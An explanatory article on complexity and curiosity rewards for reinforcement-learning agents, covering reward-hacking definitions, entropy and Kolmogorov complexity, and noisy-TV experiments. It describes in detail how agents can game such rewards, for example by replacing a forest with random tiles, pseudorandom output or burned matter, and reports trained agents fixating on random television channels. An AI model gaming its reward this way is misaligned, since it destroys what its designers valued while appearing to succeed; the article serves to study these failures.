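# How AI agents can game rewards for complexity: noise, fabricated patterns and compressor exploits

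## What is a complexity reward, and why give one to an AI agent?

A complexity reward is a reward that rises with some measure of how complex an AI agent's environment is. It is used in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error: the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a number (the reward), and over many rounds shifts towards whatever behaviour earns the largest total. Most rewards instead measure success at a task, such as points in a game. To compute a complexity reward, a program called the scorer takes a recording of the environment, such as a camera image. It returns a low number for an empty lot and should return a high one for a forest or a city. A complexity reward meant to make the agent keep existing complex things, such as ecosystems and cities, is called a structure-preservation reward.

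### The motive

A narrow goal leaves out things people care about, and an agent has no reason to spare them. *How to Pick Strawberries Safely* (Buckley, O'Hare and Collier, 2022) starts from the Strawberry Picker, Elon Musk's thought experiment about a machine that exists only to increase strawberry production. Its reward doesn't account for cities, so it levels whole cities to make room for farmland. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a mathematical result that supports this worry, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), on rewards that depend on only some of the features people care about. Maximising such a reward can make the outcome arbitrarily bad by people's own standards, provided that each extra unit of a good matters less than the last and takes more resources to get.

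Nobody knows how to list everything that matters, and a complexity reward is an attempt to do without such a list. Forests, cities and people are all intricate, while a vast strawberry field is much less so. An agent whose reward falls when intricate things disappear would have a reason to preserve them. Buckley and colleagues hope for this effect, and they also want to speed up learning. In long games the ordinary reward may arrive only at the end, whereas a complexity score can be computed from any image of the environment.

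The main proposals differ considerably in ambition. Buckley and colleagues rewarded an agent in a base-building game for the visual complexity of its surroundings, which they measured with a neural network. *Universal Ethics*, by Vidal and Delahaye, proposes an ethics in which any agent, including a machine, should preserve, augment and promote things that took a long computation to produce. A LessWrong forum post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, proposes that an all-powerful optimiser seek futures that are much easier to compute from a description of present humanity than without one. Musk argues that a maximally curious superintelligence would keep humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. Fortune (2023) reported this view, and he repeated it in a podcast of 20 October 2026, according to *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) on the Chinese site 虎嗅网.

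### Proxies and reward hacking

Vidal and Delahaye value organised complexity for its own sake. For most other purposes, complexity is a proxy, a computable quantity that designers reward in place of what they want. Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises the proxy in a way that undermines the real goal.

Skalse and colleagues gave this a formal definition. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

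J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy can be hacked if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, hacking is impossible, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). Leaving details out of the proxy is harmless only if all the omitted details combined matter no more than any single one included.

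The definition also applies to a complexity reward. Let π be the policy of leaving a forest alone and π′ the policy of felling it and covering the ground with random black and white tiles. Suppose the forest scores 600,000 points and the tiles score 1,000,000. The proxy reward is higher for π′, but any sane designer prefers π, so the proxy and the designer's true reward are a hackable pair. The proxy omits most of what the designer cared about, which is whether anything on the plot is alive or useful to anyone.

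Avoiding every such pair is a very strict requirement. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose their actions by chance), a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum over how often the agent visits each state. An agent can blend policies in any proportion, so if two rewards trade one state off against another at different rates, some blend raises one reward and lowers the other. With a finite set of policies, some useful proxies are safe without meeting either condition. The theorem establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, but leaves open whether training would ever lead from one to the other.

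*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition of reward hacking with more conditions. A proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. In the traffic example from *Correlated Proxies*, average speed is a fair sign of good traffic when people drive as they usually do. But autonomous vehicles that maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while cars on the ramps stand still, and the outcome is worse than typical human driving.

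Intricate places are often valuable in the world that evolution and people have shaped, so a designer who surveyed the planet could well find a reasonable correlation between complexity and value. But the survey would cover only states that arose without anyone trying to score well on complexity. An optimiser looks for the states where complexity is highest, and the correlation is poor evidence that complexity is still a good proxy for value there.

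Pan and colleagues (2022) sort faulty proxies into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A proxy with a misweighting error measures the right things in the wrong proportions, one with an ontological error measures a different concept from the intended one, and one with a scope error measures only part of the relevant domain. Under this scheme, a complexity reward has an ontological error because it measures intricacy instead of value. Measuring that intricacy with a camera that covers only one valley adds a scope error.

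The same researchers built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also describe runs in which the proxy and true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. So if a weak agent behaves well under a complexity reward, that is limited evidence that a stronger one will.

### Two ways to count bits

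Nearly every complexity reward builds on one of two quantities from information theory.

Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome drawn from a known probability distribution. The formula is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all possible outcomes x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so a thousand independent tosses have 1,000 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.469 bits per toss, or 469 bits for a thousand, because a good code uses very few bits for the common outcome. A machine that can print only zeros has an entropy of 0 however long it runs.

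Entropy is a property of a source, not of any single string it produces. A thousand tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 1,000 bits, even if they all happen to come up zero. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), applies to a single string x and is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. For a thousand zeros, the program prints "0" a thousand times, and a million zeros need only a slightly longer program because just the number changes. For a thousand coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, which matters for short strings but hardly at all for long ones.

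Counting gives "almost certainly" an exact meaning here. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a million of these strings has a program that saves more than 20 bits. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the general result that at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of all strings of length n have a complexity of n − c or more.

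### Why a compressor gives only an upper bound

No scorer can return K(x) itself. What it can do is run a lossless compressor, a program such as ZIP that shortens a file in such a way that a matching decompressor restores it exactly. The compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that outputs x. K(x) is the length of the shortest such program, so it cannot exceed the length of this one:

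K(x) ≤ (length of the compressed file) + (length of the decompressor).

Every lossless compressor therefore gives an upper bound on K(x), and a better compressor gives a tighter one. With unlimited time, one could approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording each shorter one that prints x. But in general one could never know that the search was over, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print x.

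No program can compute K, even in principle, and *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) gives a short proof. Suppose some program could. A search routine could then use it to take a number n, go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least 2n. The routine has a fixed length of c bits, and writing down n takes at most n bits, so a program of at most n + c bits prints a string that no program shorter than 2n bits can print. This is a contradiction when n is larger than c, because n + c is then less than 2n. The argument is related to Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", a phrase of twelve words that seems to define that number.

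*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) presents a stronger theorem, that no computable lower bound on K can grow without limit. A scorer can prove that a recording is simple by producing a short file that reproduces it, but it has no comparable way to prove that a recording is highly complex. A high score therefore shows only that the compressor used found no pattern.

For ordinary data, the compressed length may be a good enough estimate of K. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) states the working assumption that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no disguised mathematical constructs such as the digits of π, which look patternless although a short program prints them. If that holds, the compressed length is close to K. But an agent whose reward depends on the compressed length has a reason to fill its environment with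 the kind of data that the assumption excludes.

### Rewarding the world and rewarding learning

People can easily confuse a reward for the state of the world with a reward for what the agent learns from it, partly because they use the same words (novelty, richness, interest) for both.

A complexity reward in the strict sense depends only on the current state s, so the agent receives C(s), where C is the complexity measure, regardless of what it knows. A curiosity reward depends instead on the agent's predictions. As Buckley and colleagues describe it, the agent predicts the next state and is rewarded for being surprised, which makes curiosity useful only for exploring states the agent does not yet know. Some variants reward improvement in the predictions instead of the size of the error.

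A complexity reward gives an agent as much for a forest on the thousandth day as on the first, so if the forest is lost, the agent receives less reward every day afterward. Under a curiosity reward, the forest earns the agent less as its predictions improve. Once the agent can predict the forest as well as it ever will, a reward for improvement gives it nothing for keeping the trees, and it might even learn something by burning them down. Musk proposes a curiosity reward, but his conclusion that humanity survives is about the state of the world rather than the agent's learning.

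Curiosity rewards and complexity rewards also fail in different ways. Curiosity has been studied much more, but experiments with curious agents apply to complexity rewards only when the weakness comes from something both rewards share, such as giving high reward for unpredictable images.

### Five test cases

We can compare the measures by applying each one to the same plot of land, which holds one of five things. In this example, a camera records the plot as a black and white image of one million pixels, with one bit per pixel. The program lengths in the table are rough illustrations.

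| Case | What is on the plot | Shortest program for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field | Nothing; every pixel is white | A few dozen bits |
| Field of noise | Tiles whose colours follow coin tosses | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Pseudorandom output | Tiles whose colours a program computes from a secret 256-bit seed | A few thousand bits at most, yet no efficient test can tell the image from noise |
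| Living forest | Trees, undergrowth, animals | Far more than the blank field and less than noise, since leaves and branches repeat with variations |
| Fabricated pattern | Elaborate ornament that serves no one and exists to score well | Whatever the maker chooses |

A structure-preservation reward should rank the forest first and the other four well below it. Kolmogorov complexity ranks noise first, a defect that Buckley et al. and Vidal and Delahaye both point out before turning to other measures. If a designer overcorrects by rewarding compressibility, the blank field will rank first. Pseudorandom output shows how the value a measure assigns in principle can differ from what a working program reports. The fabricated pattern is the hardest of the five to identify, because "serves no one" is a value judgement, and a cathedral and a worthless ornament might produce very similar files.

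### Where gaming can enter

The measure itself may give the highest score to the wrong thing. Even if the reward were exactly K(x), an agent would earn the most by replacing the forest with noise, because noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity. The agent wouldn't be exploiting a bug, so a faster computer or a better compressor wouldn't prevent this.

Errors may also come from the program that approximates the measure. The pseudorandom plot has an exact Kolmogorov complexity close to that of the blank field, but a compressor that cannot find the seed scores it as noise. A neural network used as the scorer has its own weaknesses, which an agent can search for by trying out images.

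Even a sound complexity measure, computed without error, doesn't determine which complex things an agent should keep, because many different worlds can have the same score. If an agent clears a forest and builds a network of machines that scores one per cent higher, its reward goes up. A designer who wants that particular forest, and would not accept another structure of equal complexity, has to include something in the reward that refers to it.

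## Why does pure noise score highest on entropy and algorithmic complexity?

Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity (also called algorithmic complexity) both measure the length of a complete description, including details nobody cares about. An exact description of a lawn, for example, has to give the angle of every blade of grass. If the details follow a pattern, stating the pattern saves bits. In noise, no detail helps to predict any other, so no bits can be saved. Feldman and Crutchfield point out in *Measures of Statistical Complexity* that Kolmogorov complexity requires an account of every bit in an object, random or not, so the random parts dominate the total. Noise has only random parts, and short proofs show that it scores highest on both measures.

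### Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely

A source with four possible outcomes has an entropy of 1.75 bits if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If each outcome has probability 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits, and no other choice of probabilities reaches 2.

To prove this for any number of outcomes N, write p for the probability of an outcome. When every p equals 1/N, the entropy formula gives H = log₂ N. For any other distribution, consider how far H falls short of that value. Since the probabilities add up to 1, log₂ N is the same as Σ p log₂ N, and so

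log₂ N − H = Σ p log₂ N + Σ p log₂ p = Σ p log₂(Np).

Feldman and Crutchfield use this quantity, the relative information, to measure how far a distribution departs from uniformity. We still need to show that the relative information is never negative.

1. For every positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. (The line x − 1 touches the logarithm curve at that point and lies above it everywhere else.)
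2. Put x = 1/(Np). The inequality becomes ln(Np) ≥ 1 − 1/(Np).
3. Multiply both sides by p, which gives p ln(Np) ≥ p − 1/N. This also holds when p is 0, because the left side is then 0.
4. Add up over all N outcomes. The right side becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so the left side is at least 0.

Switching from ln to log₂ only divides the sum by a positive constant, so H never exceeds log₂ N. It equals log₂ N only if Np = 1 for every outcome, which means the distribution is uniform.

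The test plot has a million pixels and therefore 2^1,000,000 possible images. The highest possible entropy is a million bits, which an agent reaches by making every image equally likely. It can do this by tossing a fair coin for each pixel.

In practice, a scorer has to estimate the probabilities from one image. A crude scorer would count the share of black pixels, and would therefore give a full bit per pixel to a plot painted black on the left half and white on the right. A better method computes the entropy of blocks of neighbouring pixels, divides it by the block length, and repeats this for longer and longer blocks. The limit is the entropy rate, h, which is 0 for any pattern that repeats exactly and 1 bit per pixel for pixels set by coin tosses. This method removes the reward for the half-black plot, but noise still gets the highest score.

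### Almost every string is near the maximum of K

For Kolmogorov complexity, the proof has to count programs instead of averaging over probabilities. A program can print any string x of n bits by including the whole string in its code, so K(x) is at most n plus a constant. The proof then has to establish how many strings have a K(x) well below n.

The earlier count for strings of a thousand bits works for any length n and any saving c, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is

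1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so at most that many strings of length n can have such a program. The true number is lower because some programs never stop, some print strings of a different length, and some duplicate another program's output. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, fewer than one in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than c bits. For savings of at least c bits, the bound is twice as large. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) calculates the shares for c = 4, 7 and 10. The table adds c = 20 and applies all four to the million-pixel image.

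| c | Images that no program shortens by more than c bits | Lowest K for those images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 90% | 999,996 bits |
| 7 | more than 99% | 999,993 bits |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 999,990 bits |
| 20 | more than 99.9999% | 999,980 bits |

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states that, for a suitable constant c, over 99 per cent of strings of any length n have a complexity between n − c and n + c.

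An agent therefore needs no skill to score well on K. If it tosses a coin once for each tile, the chance that the resulting pattern's K is more than 20 bits below a million is less than one in a million. The agent doesn't need to confirm this afterwards, and it couldn't, because no program can compute K.

### What a compressor reports

Real compressors produce the same ranking. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) measured how much standard compressors shrink several kinds of data. PNG, an image format, compressed photographs from the ImageNet collection to 58.5 per cent of their original size, and LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, compressed them to 57.9 per cent. Random data stayed at 100.0 per cent under both.

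Applying the PNG figure to the test plot gives only a rough comparison, because a forest in pure black and white might compress somewhat better or worse than an average photograph. The value for the blank field is an estimate for a ZIP-type compressor, which replaces long repeated runs with short references.

| Case | Compressed size | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field | about 1,000 bits | 0.1% |
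| Living forest | about 585,000 bits | 58.5% |
| Field of noise | about 1,000,000 bits | 100% |

An agent rewarded for compressed size would raise its reward by about 71 per cent if it replaced the forest with noise. The gain is larger for data that compresses well. LZMA2 reduced a large body of Wikipedia text to 23.0 per cent of its size and recorded speech to 29.9 per cent, so replacing the text with random characters would more than quadruple the score. This reward ranks static highest, then photographs, then written language.

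The counting argument also shows how unusual the forest is. Its image can be shortened by about 415,000 bits, and fewer than one image in 2⁴¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ (a number of about 125,000 digits) can be shortened by more than that. An agent that tries arrangements at random will practically never produce anything like a forest, but nearly everything it tries will score higher than a forest does.

### Heat counts as complexity too

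Measuring the complexity of the matter on the plot, instead of a camera's picture of it, makes the problem far worse, because nearly all of the entropy in ordinary matter lies in the positions and motions of its molecules.

López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet note in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* that Shannon's formula, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k, gives thermodynamic entropy when all states are equally likely. Physicists measure that entropy in joules per kelvin. With k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K, one bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K, so one joule per kelvin is about 10²³ bits.

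Suppose an agent warms one litre of water from 293 to 294 K, which is one degree at about room temperature. A litre of water has a mass of about 1 kg, and each kilogram takes about 4,184 joules to warm by one degree. The entropy rises by

ΔS = 4,184 × ln(294/293) ≈ 14.3 J/K.

Dividing the entropy increase by 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K per bit gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ bits. A 2-kilowatt kettle supplies the heat for this increase in roughly two seconds. Kolmogorov complexity rises by about as much because, by the counting argument, the number of bits needed to specify a typical arrangement of the molecules is nearly as large as the entropy in bits.

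For comparison, *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026) puts the data generated worldwide in 2025 at 6.9 petabytes per second. Larini heads IDC, the market research company that produced the estimate. That is about 218 zettabytes over the year (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), or 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits. A Chinese government report implies a slightly smaller total. China produced 52.26 zettabytes in 2025, about 27.44 per cent of the world's data (张, 2026, *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB*), which would make the world total about 190 zettabytes, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ bits. So a kettle adds about as many bits in two seconds as the world's machines produced in 2025.

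This comparison still favours the data, because IDC (2025) counts everything created, captured, replicated and consumed, including every copy. Larini says that only a tenth of the total is original content, and warming the litre adds nearly nine times as many bits as that tenth. Larini expects the rate to reach 17.1 petabytes per second by 2029, but warming the litre by three degrees would add at least as many bits as that year's total.

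Heat also scores far higher on entropy than living things do. Szabo (1994) observes in *Measuring Complexity* that a hot gas and the DNA of a California condor both take many bits to describe. A bird's genome has roughly 1.2 billion letters, or 2.4 billion bits at two bits per letter. Warming the litre adds as many bits as about 600 trillion such genomes, so a reward for total entropy would give the agent almost no reason to save the condor.

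A structure-preservation reward based on physical entropy would even give the agent a reason to burn down the condor's habitat, since every tree burned would raise the score. Burning a kilogram of dry wood releases roughly 18 million joules. Once that heat has spread into surroundings at 293 K, it has added about 61,000 J/K of entropy, over 4,000 times as much as the litre of water.

An ordinary camera doesn't record individual molecules, so the molecular disorder in a kettle of hot water doesn't raise a score computed from its images. López-Ruiz and colleagues stress that complexity depends on the scale of observation. A computer chip is a tangle of components under a microscope and a black box with a neat row of pins to the naked eye. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) deliberately uses a coarse scale to define a measure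 of complexity that can rise and then fall while entropy only rises. But if the reward is plain entropy or compressed size, an agent can still score highly by making random tiles large enough to show up at the coarse scale.

### Rewarding a middling level of entropy

The blank field scores near zero, the noise scores near the maximum and the forest scores in between, so a designer might reward scores in the middle. The agent would then lose reward for making the plot too orderly or too random.

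Physicists had already looked for a quantity with this shape, for reasons unconnected with AI. In 1995 López-Ruiz and colleagues began with two systems that physicists regard as simple. One is a perfect crystal, whose atoms follow strict rules, so its entropy is close to zero. The other is an ideal gas, which is equally likely to be in any of its states and so has maximum entropy. To give both a complexity of zero, they multiplied the entropy by a second factor, which they called disequilibrium:

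C = H · D, where D = Σ (p − 1/N)².

The score multiplies entropy, H, by D, the distance from the uniform distribution. A perfect crystal has a large D but almost no entropy, and an ideal gas has high entropy but a D of zero, so both score zero or close to it. Anything between these extremes gets a positive score.

With only two states, such as a tile that is black or white, C depends on entropy alone. It peaks when one state has a probability of about 0.11, which gives an entropy of about half a bit. If a designer applied this measure to each tile separately, the agent could reach the maximum score by colouring a random 11 per cent of the tiles black and leaving the rest white.

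With more than two states, distributions with the same entropy can have different values of C, so the measure is no longer a function of entropy alone. In 1998, Feldman and Crutchfield pointed out a different fault. Entropy grows in proportion to the size of the system, but D can never exceed 1, and for a large class of processes it shrinks exponentially as the system grows. By their formula for a row of independent coins, each with an 11 per cent chance of heads, C is about 0.15 for one coin and 0.56 for ten, but only about 0.00000002 for a hundred. In their view, C should be zero for any number of coins, because independent coins have no structure.

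They also report an earlier finding by Anteneodo and Plastino that, when the number of states is very large, C is highest if one state has a probability of 2/3 and all the others share the rest equally. An agent could produce this distribution on the test plot by choosing at random, leaving the field blank with probability 2/3 and otherwise filling it with noise. It would therefore get the highest score by switching randomly between pure order and pure disorder, even though C is designed to give nothing to either.

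Feldman and Crutchfield then tried to repair the measure. They replaced D with the relative information from the proof above, which does grow with the size of the system. For a long binary sequence, the new measure divided by the square of the length approaches

h(1 − h),

where h is the entropy rate in bits per symbol. This is 0 at h = 0 and h = 1 and peaks at 1/4 when h = 1/2. It has the intended shape but depends only on how random the system is, and they call it "over-universal" for that reason. They give the example of a paramagnet, a collection of tiny magnets that do not affect one another. It can have the same score as a system at its critical point, where magnets influence each other over any distance.

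Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, make the same objection to a family of measures by Shiner, Davison and Landsberg. These have the form Δᵅ(1 − Δ)ᵝ, where Δ is the entropy as a fraction of its maximum. Changing α and β moves the peak, which lies at Δ = α/(α + β), but two systems with the same Δ still get the same score, however different their structure.

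*Defining Complexity* accepts much of Feldman and Crutchfield's analysis but argues that C, the original measure, still has a legitimate place among statistical measures, and that someone might yet improve it without reducing it to a function of entropy. López-Ruiz and colleagues also showed that C can pick out interesting behaviour. In the logistic map, a simple equation that produces regular or chaotic sequences depending on one parameter, C climbs steeply near a transition out of chaos and drops to zero once the sequence becomes periodic. This is useful to a physicist studying a system that nobody has arranged to score well, but a reward has to hold up against an agent that chooses the system.

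### Filling half the field with noise

Suppose the designer sets a target of half the maximum, or 500,000 bits. The agent clears the forest, leaves half the plot white and tosses a coin for each tile in the other half. There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely images, so the entropy is exactly 500,000 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly within a few dozen bits of that, and a compressor's output is 500,000 bits plus a small amount for the white half.

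The table gives the scores under the rule h(1 − h), with compressed size as a share of the original standing in for h.

| What is on the plot | h | h(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Field of noise | 1 | 0 |
| Living forest | 0.585 | 0.243 |
| Half blank, half noise | 0.5 | 0.250 |

The rule scores the forest far above the blank field and the full field of noise. But it scores the half-filled field about 3 per cent higher than the forest, so an agent that maximises reward will clear the trees.

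Rewarding a different function of entropy would not help, wherever the designer puts its peak. By covering the right fraction of the plot with noise, the agent can set the entropy to any whole number of bits from zero to a million, so it can always pick the number that earns the highest reward. The forest can at best match that reward.

A designer who knew the forest's score could set the target at that score, 585,000 bits. The agent would then gain nothing by felling the trees, but it would lose nothing either if it replaced them with 585,000 random tiles. Any other goal would break the tie. An agent also rewarded for strawberries could lay the tiles on 58.5 per cent of the plot and cover the rest with white-roofed greenhouses. Even without the strawberries, the forest's score would drift from the target as leaves fell and trees grew, while the tiles' score would stay the same.

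The designer can rule out the half-and-half field by requiring a medium score in every small patch of the plot, since each patch of that field is either blank or full noise. The agent can then use the sparse dots, where each tile has an 11 per cent chance of being black, independently of its neighbours, and every patch large enough to measure has an entropy of about half a bit per tile. If the designer shrinks the patches or moves the target, the agent only has to change the share of black tiles.

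## What have experiments with curious agents shown about noise?

Noise scores highest on entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, but an agent still has to find it and prefer it to everything else it can reach. Experiments with curious agents are evidence about whether agents do this, because many curious agents also earn reward for unpredictable detail.

### From prediction error to learning progress

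*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to two 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One proposed the basic curiosity reward, which the agent receives for errors in its own predictions. As the agent learns about a place, its errors shrink and it moves on.

Rewarding prediction error fails when the error cannot shrink. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Researchers call any endless source of unpredictable observations a noisy TV, after the example of an agent that sits in front of a screen full of static. Schmidhuber's other paper changed the reward from the error to the fall in error over time, which is now called learning progress. The agent then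 gets no reward for watching the coin, because the error stays at 0.25.

The difference between the two rewards corresponds to the statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which more data can't reduce. Prediction error includes both, but a curious agent should be rewarded only for the epistemic part.

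Schmidhuber later restated learning progress in terms of compression. The agent stores its observations and keeps improving the program that compresses them. Its reward, compression progress, is the number of bits each improvement saves on the same stored data. If a recording of a repeating pattern takes 900,000 bits before the agent notices the repetition and 50,000 afterward, the agent earns a one-time reward of 850,000 bits. A recording of a million coin tosses stays at about a million bits whatever program compresses it, so the agent earns practically nothing from it. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has objected that an agent could earn this reward by encrypting data and then deciphering it.

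Researchers were slow to use learning progress in large systems because it took a lot of computation. Those who wanted to train many agents in parallel went back to prediction error and looked for other ways to deal with noise.

### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents often played well without being rewarded for the game's score. With one way of processing the images, they collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The researchers think this happened because game designers lay out levels to lead a player from one new thing to the next, so novelty and success tend to coincide. Complexity and value are correlated in a similar way in places that people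 and evolution have shaped.

They also argued from theory that an agent that maximises surprise will look for the outcomes with the highest entropy. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened, so even with a perfect model the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome. A regular process can have the same effect if a weak model or a restricted view makes it look unpredictable. A field of pseudorandom tiles, for example, would work as a noisy TV for any agent that cannot find the seed.

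The games in the study had not shown this effect, so the researchers built a test for it. They used a virtual 3D maze of nine rooms, and the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received 1 point for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

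The television "drastically slows down learning", as Burda and colleagues put it, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The effect was weaker than the thought experiment suggests, since the screen didn't hold all of the agents forever. But these agents also had a goal to draw them away from the television.

An earlier remedy also failed in the maze. One group of agents used inverse dynamics features, which come from a network trained to predict the agent's action from the images before and after a step. The network does not need information about things the agent cannot affect, so it should filter out a television that changes by itself. It did not filter out the television in the maze because the agent had the remote control. An agent with a complexity reward would be in a similar position, since it can lay the random tiles itself.

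### Random network distillation

A few months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a reward that does not involve predicting the future.

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. This target network turns any image x into a list of numbers, f(x). The numbers have no meaning, but the same image always produces the same ones.
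2. Create a predictor network, f̂, and train it to reproduce the target's output on the images that the agent has seen.
3. Pay the agent the squared difference ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² for each image it sees.

The predictor does well on images like those it has trained on and badly on others, so the reward is high for unfamiliar images. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new examples of that digit. A perfect training method might copy the target network exactly, making the error zero even on unfamiliar images, but ordinary training did not do this.

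The argument that random network distillation is immune to noise starts from four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, a random target, missing information or a model too limited for the task, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the first is a sign of novelty. In random network distillation, the target isn't random, because f(x) is fixed once x is known, and the predictor is capable of the task because it can have the same architecture as the target. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, announced that these choices made the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

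The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Agents using random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753. When the researchers changed only the prediction task, so that the agent predicted features of the next image, the average dropped to 400, which was lower than the 2,497 scored by agents with no curiosity.

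This game contained a noisy TV by accident. It was set to repeat the agent's previous action at random moments, a common precaution against agents that memorise a sequence of moves. At the boundary between two rooms, one repeated step decided which room appeared on the screen, and no model could predict which one. The agent settled there and kept crossing back and forth.

### Random network distillation meets more noise

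Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the claim of immunity in MiniGrid, a set of simple tile-based worlds. Their agents explored four or six rooms and could press a button that replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. Agents using random network distillation explored well without the button but poorly with it.

The argument for immunity did not account for how many different images noise can produce. The target's output for any single image of static is fixed, so the predictor could learn it, but the static keeps changing. If an agent re-tossed the million tiles of the test plot every second, it would almost certainly never see the same image twice. The predictor would keep receiving images it had not trained on, so the randomness in the input would be treated as novelty.

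The same study tested ensembles, groups of networks that all predict the next observation, and rewarded the agent according to how much the networks disagreed. On a coin toss, all the networks should eventually predict 0.5, so the disagreement disappears. This worked in MiniGrid but failed in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the button replaced the next frame with a random arrangement of small photographs. Random network distillation and inverse dynamics features failed there too. The researchers suggest that these methods break down when a trap contains many novel states. In *Super Mario Bros.*, ensembles did considerably worse with uniformly random pixels than with photographs, and random pixels can produce far more distinct images.

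Their own method, the aleatoric mapping agent, uses a network with two outputs, a prediction μ of the next observation s and an estimate Σ of how far off that prediction will be because of randomness. The reward is

r = ‖s − μ‖² − η · Tr(Σ),

where Tr(Σ) adds up the predicted variances of all the pixels and η sets how strongly they count. For the fair coin, the squared error is 0.25 and the correct variance is also 0.25, so the reward is 0 when η is 1. With η at 2, the value used for the two video games, every toss costs the agent 0.25.

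In the games with the button, this agent outperformed all the alternatives, and with random pixels in *Super Mario Bros.* it was the only one that did not fail badly. But its performance depends on a second setting, λ. The training rule minimises (squared error)/σ² + λ log σ² for each pixel, so the best σ² is the expected squared error divided by λ. Setting λ = 1 should therefore give the correct variance, while λ = 10 gives a tenth of it and leaves nine-tenths of the reward for noise in place. In MiniGrid, adding the button cut the number of new states visited from 44 to 3 at λ = 10 and from 85 to 5 at λ = 1. Only λ = 0.1, which exaggerates the variance tenfold, kept the agent exploring: it visited 100 new states without the button and 92 with it. The researchers found that MiniGrid's sparse observations made the network predict too little uncertainty, and chose the setting to compensate.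 They also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which an exploring agent encounters often.

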